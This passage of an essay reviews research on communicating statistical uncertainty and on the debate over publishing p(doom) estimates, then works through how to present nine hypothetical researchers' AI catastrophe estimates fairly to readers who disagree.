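The results also held outside the laboratory. On the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the other readers did.

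All of those numbers described the present or the past, which someone could in principle look up, whereas AI risk estimates are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both kinds of number. In the spring of 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily deaths or a projection for the following week, which was 591 a day with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not detectably reduce trust in either case. However, Kerr and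 colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a range around future COVID-19 deaths made people trust scientists less, so it is still unclear whether ranges around forecasts reduce trust.

Giving a range sometimes raises trust in scientists. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues on a national sample of 1,174 Americans. Some read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet in the next century. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the second group. But among participants who then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", the share was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only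 the single estimate.

That is awkward for anyone writing about AI. Saying that experts' estimates run from 1 to 25 percent resembles giving the best and worst cases. An honest writer would add that there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against, and that resembles the storm surge.

Readers may reward a range when they think the outcome depends on chance and punish it when they think a competent person would know the answer. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested this in several ways. In one study, 199 people judged five others who had given the total score of a basketball final as a single figure or a range. They thought better of people who gave narrower answers when the game had been played three days earlier, but preferred ranges of moderate width when it was to be played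 that evening. In another study, 700 people chose among applicants for a job as a stock trader. Those who had seen a chart that made the share price look random leaned more towards applicants who gave ranges.

This could explain why a range helped with sea levels a century away but not with unemployment, though Kerr and colleagues found no such difference between this week's deaths and next week's. It also suggests how Ruth and Martin might judge the same expert differently. If Ruth thinks the danger depends on facts about how AI systems work, she may think an expert who offers 1 to 30 percent hasn't done the work. Martin may appreciate the expert's honesty if he thinks the danger depends on politics and luck. Nobody seems to have tested this with estimates of AI risk.

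Readers also think less of a range when it comes from experts who contradict each other. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) gave 130 students two experts' forecasts of sea level rise. In one version, one expert said 10 inches and the other said 40. In another, both said 10 to 40. In a third, one said 10 to 25 and the other 25 to 40. The lowest value, highest value and average were the same in every version, but the students rated the forecasts of 10 and 40 least favourably and the shared range most favourably.

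In a second study, students rated forecasts that partly overlapped much as they rated forecasts that agreed, and they rated forecasts that only touched or had a gap between them much as they rated forecasts that conflicted. When the forecasts were lopsided, the students also gave ranges that were too narrow and put the most likely value further below the average. AI risk estimates are both contradictory and lopsided, and people nearly always see them as single figures without each expert's own range.

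Asking people how much they trust a forecast doesn't show how they react when it turns out wrong. In their second experiment, McMahon and colleagues had 1,600 people in Britain forecast inflation before and after seeing a central bank's forecast, shown either as a line or as a fan chart. At first, the line moved people's forecasts slightly closer to the bank's than the fan chart did. Then participants learned the actual figure, which missed the forecast by a randomly assigned amount. People moved away from the bank's forecasts, particularly after a large miss that took inflation further from where the bank expected it to settle. Those who had seen the fan chart moved away less, so the line lost part of its early advantage.

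More trust is not always better, either. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry found that the public version had not made clear enough the intelligence services' warnings about the limits of their evidence, which made the dossier more persuasive than its evidence justified.

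### Agreement between opposed readers

The most direct evidence that a display can reduce selective reading still comes from Dieckmann and colleagues, who found that readers' worldviews had less influence on how they interpreted a range once the correct interpretation was clear. Other studies offer related evidence about trust. In van der Bles and colleagues' migration experiment, people who viewed immigration favourably trusted the official figures more than people who didn't, and adding a range changed this gap very little. The sea level results were also much the same for both American parties. So a range doesn't seem to widen the gap in trust between the two sides, but these results don't show whether both sides take the same number from the range.

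In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) asked 1,000 Americans to interpret invented results about gun control or a skin cream. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities that had banned concealed handguns and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Crime therefore fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban and only 16 percent of the others, but many people see 223 and conclude that the ban made things worse. Half of the participants first saw the figures in a table, and half as two lines of equal length, each divided in proportion to the numbers.

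The lines raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 56 percent. (Yu and Opfer call this 75 percent greater accuracy, but 75 percent is the rise in the odds of a correct answer.) They helped as much with the skin cream as with guns, so they made the sums easier but didn't specifically reduce political bias. Accuracy depended more on whether the data matched prior beliefs among people who were better with numbers, and the lines didn't clearly weaken this pattern. The pattern also appeared with the skin cream, and political affiliation didn't produce the same one, which suggests that prior belief mattered more than party loyalty.

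A rough calculation shows that readers can understand a display better without agreeing more. Suppose every reader had the average chance of answering correctly, which was 43 percent with the table and 56 percent with the lines. Two randomly chosen readers would then give the same answer 51 percent of the time with either display (0.43² + 0.57² for the table, 0.56² + 0.44² for the lines). Accuracy was 13 points higher with the lines, but agreement would be the same. A display has to get most readers to the right answer before it increases agreement among them.

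People shown a statistic may still not adopt it. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, asked 399 American women to imagine that their baby would be born extremely early. The women saw an icon array, a grid of small figures, some of them marked, showing that 15 or 45 of every 100 such babies survive with intensive care. Some then had to state, as a percentage, what this meant for their own baby's chances. The researchers hoped this would make the number harder to dismiss, but these women's gut feelings about survival were just as over-optimistic as the other women's. Those feelings, not the survival rate they had seen, predicted which treatment the women chose.

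*Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays* (2026) reports something similar for people choosing between two treatments. These people interpreted the risk of death in favour of the treatment they were already leaning towards, about as much as they did with other information. Doctors often recommend icon arrays, which may well help people read a risk correctly but don't seem to stop them from interpreting it to suit what they want or already prefer. Ruth could count the dots, correctly report a median of 5 percent, and still feel that nothing will happen.

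The closest test of showing every answer involved voters, not experts. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions of political polarization* compares three charts of the two sides' views on a divisive issue: bars with a shortened axis, which exaggerates the gap; bars with the full axis; and a histogram built from icons, which also shows how the answers are spread and where the two sides overlap. The choice of chart significantly changed how party supporters saw each other, even though they presumably held strong views on the issue. That is encouraging for a chart with one dot per expert, but the participants were judging how divided people are and were not asked which side was right.

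### Advice built on this evidence

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, has turned research of this kind into instructions for its own staff. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) separates audiences into entry, informed and technical levels. Press officers write for the entry and informed levels, and scientists supply the detail for the technical level. The guidance covers eight ways to express uncertainty, from a conclusion with no stated uncertainty, through verbal descriptions and precise or approximate probabilities, to full probability distributions.

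Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was limited overall, so some of the advice rests on judgement, and that EFSA's own focus groups and multilingual survey had design flaws. They call for research on whether different formats lead people to different decisions, and on how to explain subjective probabilities to the public. The second question matters for AI risk because nearly every estimate of it is a subjective probability.

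Official advice can also conflict with later evidence. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts but keep some way of communicating uncertainty. Two years later, the fan chart performed best overall in tests by McMahon and colleagues. The Bank published their study as a working paper without endorsing its conclusions.

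EFSA's guidance is also written for a panel that has reached a joint assessment and needs to explain how sure it is. None of the eight expressions is specifically for experts who have looked at the same evidence and given estimates of 1 percent and 90 percent.

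## How should a spread of AI risk estimates be presented?

Advice on showing uncertainty usually assumes that there is a number worth showing. Many people think this is not true of AI risk, and that a list of estimates from 1 to 90 percent misleads readers however good the chart is.

### Should anyone publish the numbers?

The fullest case against using these estimates in policy comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider how a forecaster could defend a number to a doubter. She could count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. She could calculate the number from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how much rarer larger ones are, and physics gives a rough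 idea of how large a disastrous one would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. That leaves her own judgment, which a doubter can assess only by her record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't settle the matter either. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Both figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation puts the smaller figure at about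 100,000, which is still impractical.

They accept forecasting but object to governments using the numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, because a government owes the people it burdens a reason they could accept. They also list several reasons the estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it, and stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment.

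They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because, they argue, the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but a reader who looks only for upward biases will end up at the low end of any list. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader reasonably asked in the comments how they could know that if nobody can forecast the risk.

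Other critics are more concerned with how the public understands the estimates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. People usually hold forecasters to account by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford points out that this doesn't work if the event is everyone's death. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that the number still misleads because people assume it comes from a known procedure, as most probabilities they encounter do, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds. A client whose financial adviser had put the chance of ruin at 0.05 percent would be angry to learn that it was a guess, even a sincere one.

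Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many hunches only produces another hunch. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, asks people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

Scott Alexander defends such estimates in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability never shows how much evidence lies behind it. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a coin you know is biased without knowing which way. He says anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can ask. He is right about probability, but a newspaper reader can't ask, so whoever publishes the number needs to include that information with it.

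Leaving out the number causes problems too. Alexander notes that "unlikely" covers both 5 and 25 percent, though a space agency planning a Mars mission would act differently on each. Readers of the IPCC's climate reports often took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three. Words also make it easier for people to reach the conclusion they want. Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested this in an accounting setting, where people often have a reason to prefer one conclusion. Participants' assessments were more biased in words than in numbers, yet seemed easier to justify, because someone who has written "somewhat possible" can later decide that it meant something else. The participants chose the words themselves, but Ruth and Martin, as readers, could reinterpret an expert's "small but serious chance" in the same way.

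Numerical estimates can also be checked for consistency. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-aided cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. But a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk means the estimate before the attack should be at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person gave. Hickman meant the example to show something else, and nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had gone from "negligible" to "more concerned".

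However, people can feel differently about the same number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, sympathizes with their standards but strongly disagrees with them about the risk. She compares science to a court that throws out rumours even when they are true. She guesses that relaxing the rules for policy in general would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. But she argues that waiting for better evidence is also a risk, because science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus, and AI may not leave that much time. In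 2025 the evaluator METR published a trial in which AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, the design broke down because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. These examples don't make any particular estimate more reliable.

Some people who are very worried about AI dislike the numbers as well. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works, and that the number has become a kind of astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. *In partial defence of p(doom)* instead treats the number as a way to start a conversation. An AI developer who says 1 percent and one who says 80 percent need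 to talk about different things, and either can be asked why. The number works well for this in conversation but badly in a headline, where readers can't ask.

Valentine weighs four things an expert could do instead of giving a bare number. A full explanation "does not usually survive being quoted out of context". Vague words leave out the estimate, and refusing to answer conveys almost nothing. The expert can also quote a survey of other experts, which is accurate but isn't a personal answer. Journalists and officials don't need to give a personal answer, so quoting a survey is the best of the four for them. Hubinger's 10 percent reached a mass audience without anyone's permission, so the practical choice is usually between one number on its own and a fuller set of estimates.

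### Nine estimates and the headlines they allow

Suppose nine AI researchers estimate the chance that AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. The middle half of the answers runs from 1 to 20 percent.

| Summary | All nine | Without the 90% answer | If the lowest answer were one in a million |
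|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Mean | 19.8% | 11.1% | 19.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Answers of 10% or more | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each answer to odds (10 percent is 1 to 9), multiplying the nine odds together, taking the ninth root and converting the result back to a percentage. Forecasters often use it to combine estimates that differ by large factors, because changing an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly affects the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest answers. In the last column, one researcher's change from a tiny number to an even smaller one halves the result. A single answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament seven people answered zero to the question about extinction by AI.

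The choice has mattered in practice. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, using a model whose inputs varied over several orders of magnitude, and warned that "means are misleading" in such cases. *dissolving ai risk*, an online discussion of the essay, includes a defence of that method, along with a concession that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

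Ruth and Martin could each write accurate headlines about the nine researchers:

- Most AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 5 percent or less
- Typical AI researcher sees 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe
- AI researchers put chance of catastrophe at one in five, on average
- Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe

A headline that suits neither of them would be "AI researchers split on catastrophe: four of nine say 2 percent or less, four say 10 percent or more". The text under it could read:

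> Nine AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. They answered 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent. Four said 2 percent or less, four said 10 percent or more, and the middle answer was 5. The average is about 20 percent, and half of that comes from the single answer of 90. The organizers invited 30 people, and the nine who replied gave personal judgments, not the results of a calculation.

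The third sentence covers both halves of the panel, so anyone who quotes it has to include both or visibly cut it short. The average is included because a committee member who trusts all nine equally should use it, and leaving it out would favour Ruth. Where the average comes from is explained in the same sentence. Ruth and Martin can still disagree about whether 5 percent is a small risk, as Ruth might call it, or an appalling one, as Martin might.

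### Six practices and the evidence for them

The summary follows most of the practices in the table. "Tested" means an experiment has compared readers who saw something similar with readers who didn't. "Inferred" means the practice follows from what is known about how readers or experts go wrong. Nobody seems to have tested any of these practices on AI risk estimates with readers who already disagree.

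| Practice | For the nine researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State the outcome, date and condition | More than a tenth of humanity, by 2100, whatever the speed of AI progress | Inferred |
| Say who was asked and who answered | 30 invited, nine answered, all AI researchers | Inferred |
| Show every estimate | All nine answers, in order | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Separate disagreement from uncertainty | Each best guess with that person's own range | Partly tested |
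| Split by scenario | Two answers each, for rapid and slower AI progress | Inferred |
| Say how the numbers were reached | Personal judgments, typed as percentages | Inferred |

Relying this much on inference is normal in this field. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* describes an effort to set standards for collecting expert judgments about medical treatments. For almost every choice of method, the researchers found no good empirical evidence behind the existing advice, but they still recommended methods.

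An estimate should state its outcome, date and condition, and people most often leave out the condition. The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread suggests separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. One commenter worried that people would quote the first number as if it were the second, which is likely unless both appear together. An estimate should also state what it assumes about safety work, even if the assumption is only "about as much effort as now". Asteroid risk has a natural baseline in which nobody deflects the asteroid, but a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

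The median of a small panel can depend heavily on who was invited. If the organizers of the nine-person panel had added three people who answered 25, 30 and 40 percent, the median would have risen from 5 to 15 percent. Adding three people who answered 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent would have lowered it to 1.5 percent. Climate researchers have met the same problem with the IPCC's collection of emissions scenarios. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* reports that several of the published medians depended considerably on whichever model had supplied the most scenarios. Weighting the models didn't solve this, because the median then depended on the weights.

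One option is to show every estimate. The same study points out that medians and percentiles show how widely results are spread but not whether different models agree. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) proposes giving policymakers the combined verdict, the individual opinions and a neutral map of the arguments. The experiments are less encouraging. A chart built from icons changed how party supporters saw each other, but people looking at dots for nine inflation forecasters saw almost no more uncertainty in them than in a single line.

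The choice of axis also affects how the spread looks. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, five of the nine answers fall in the leftmost twentieth of the chart, and the answers of 50 and 90 look like outliers. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the risk by ten, the answers are spread fairly evenly and 5 percent is near the middle. Printing the nine numbers as a list avoids the choice. A list isn't practical for a survey of thousands, but the number of answers in each band can be given instead.

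Suppose one researcher's best guess is 5 percent, but she says a good argument could move her anywhere from 1 to 30. Another's is 20 percent, with a range of 3 to 50. Their views are much closer than their best guesses suggest. Readers need both ranges to see this, and averaging them doesn't help. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), giving equal weight to three experts' distributions produced a combined curve with two peaks, which is implausible as the view of any one expert.

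Benjamin and Budescu, in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, note that people can blame disagreement on the experts, who may be incompetent or biased, or on the subject, which may be complicated or partly random. Readers who see that the experts are themselves unsure have more reason to blame the subject, though this is a guess. Alexander would object to asking experts for ranges at all, since he thinks that probabilities about probabilities are poorly defined outside toy examples. Asking how much a good argument might change someone's estimate is a less precise question, but people can answer it.

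**Scenarios.** *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* notes that conditional projections of epidemics usually don't say how likely the conditions are. For AI risk, readers also need to know how likely each scenario is. Suppose the researchers at 2 and 5 percent both put the risk at 11 percent if AI progress is rapid and 1 percent if it isn't. Their overall estimates differ because the first gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the second gives it 40 percent. They agree about the risk in each scenario and disagree only about the speed of AI progress, which the next few years will reveal. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes its catastrophe estimates by scenario.

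Scenarios can also mislead. *Lost in Projection*, a study of local climate risk assessments, found that planners lost the uncertainty by picking a single scenario or taking the median of several. In 2000 the IPCC published four main scenarios, with no central one, so that nobody would mistake the middle for the most likely, though its latest report used five. Two or four scenarios seem safer than three because an even number has no middle one.

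Splitting the estimates by scenario is better than splitting them between optimists and pessimists, because it puts every researcher in both halves. Statisticians who design drug trials have suggested separating optimists from pessimists when a group disagrees widely, although *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) warns that the two halves could then support conflicting conclusions. The lowest four of the nine answers average 0.9 percent and the highest four average 42.5 percent, so that split would give Ruth and Martin each a ready-made number.

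Estimates should be presented with a note on how they were obtained, because the format of the question can affect the answer. College graduates gave far lower estimates of extinction by AI in the form "1 in X" than in percentages. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the pull of numbers people already have in mind. The essay also describes a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Readers can allow for this if they know that someone entered an estimate in a percentage box after thinking for a minute.

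Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons. Giving reasons may also make readers feel less uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment in which news stories that mentioned disagreement among climate scientists made the science seem more uncertain, while stories that put findings in context made it seem less so. But context should make readers feel less uncertain only when the science is fairly settled, so this experiment isn't a reason to expect or want the same effect for AI risk.

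### Testing the display before publishing it

Organizers can find out whether a display works before they release it. They ask a few hundred people how worried they are about AI, then randomly show each of them one version. After taking the display away, they ask: "If you put the nine researchers in order, what did the middle one say?" The important figure is the gap between worried and unworried readers, compared across versions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

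| Version | Unworried readers' average answer | Worried readers' average answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Between 0.1% and 90%" | 12% | 34% | 22 points |
| "19.8% on average" | 18% | 21% | 3 points |
| All nine answers | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The question is about the researchers, not about AI, so it has a correct answer, 5 percent, and readers' prior beliefs about the risk can hardly justify a gap in their answers. Readers of the second version agree with each other because they have all mistaken the average for the middle answer, so the organizers should check accuracy as well as the gap. A second question, such as how many of the nine said 10 percent or more, would identify people who remember only one number.

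A study needs many readers to detect small differences between versions. If answers within each group typically vary by about 15 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two gaps requires roughly 280 readers in each of four groups, or about 1,100 in all. Detecting a 10-point difference requires about 70 in each group.

Most people will never see the display, only what someone writes about it. A more realistic test would give the display to several journalists, ask each for a headline and two sentences, and show readers only those. If worried and unworried readers still give similar answers, they are interpreting the summary consistently even after journalists have reworded it.

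### What a fuller display costs

The sample summary above takes nearly 100 words, compared with two for "5 percent", and it still leaves out the individual ranges and the scenarios. Paid participants in a test will read all of it, but people scrolling through the news may not. Organizers could put the split headline first and the rest underneath, since readers can understand that line on its own.

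A fuller display can also look more scientific than it is. If the researcher at 90 percent had said 80, the mean would have been 18.7 instead of 19.8, so the decimal is not meaningful and "about 20 percent" is more honest. Alexander cites studies in which superforecasters' extra digit was informative, with events they called 23 percent likely happening closer to 23 percent of the time than to 20. But those forecasters had practice, and their questions had outcomes that became known. If Shendruk is right that the AI risk estimates are only hunches, nine labelled hunches with ranges and scenarios may impress readers more than a single hunch would, which is a reason to keep the words "personal judgments" as prominent as the numbers.

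The presenter also has a lot of influence over how readers see the estimates. The split headline uses cut-offs of 2 and 10 percent, which leave equal numbers on each side of the median. An organizer who preferred Ruth's view could have written that seven of the nine said 20 percent or less. One who preferred Martin's could have written that two of the nine thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. The organizer can shift the picture further by choosing the outcome, the invitees and the scenarios, and readers can't see the options the organizer rejected.

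Organizers can limit this by publishing their choices, including the invitation list and the cut-offs, before they collect any answers. They could also have one worried and one unworried person agree on the wording in advance. They can then release every answer, so that anyone who distrusts the summary can write another. Ruth and Martin can still pick their own numbers from the full list, but anyone who reads their headlines can check what they left out.
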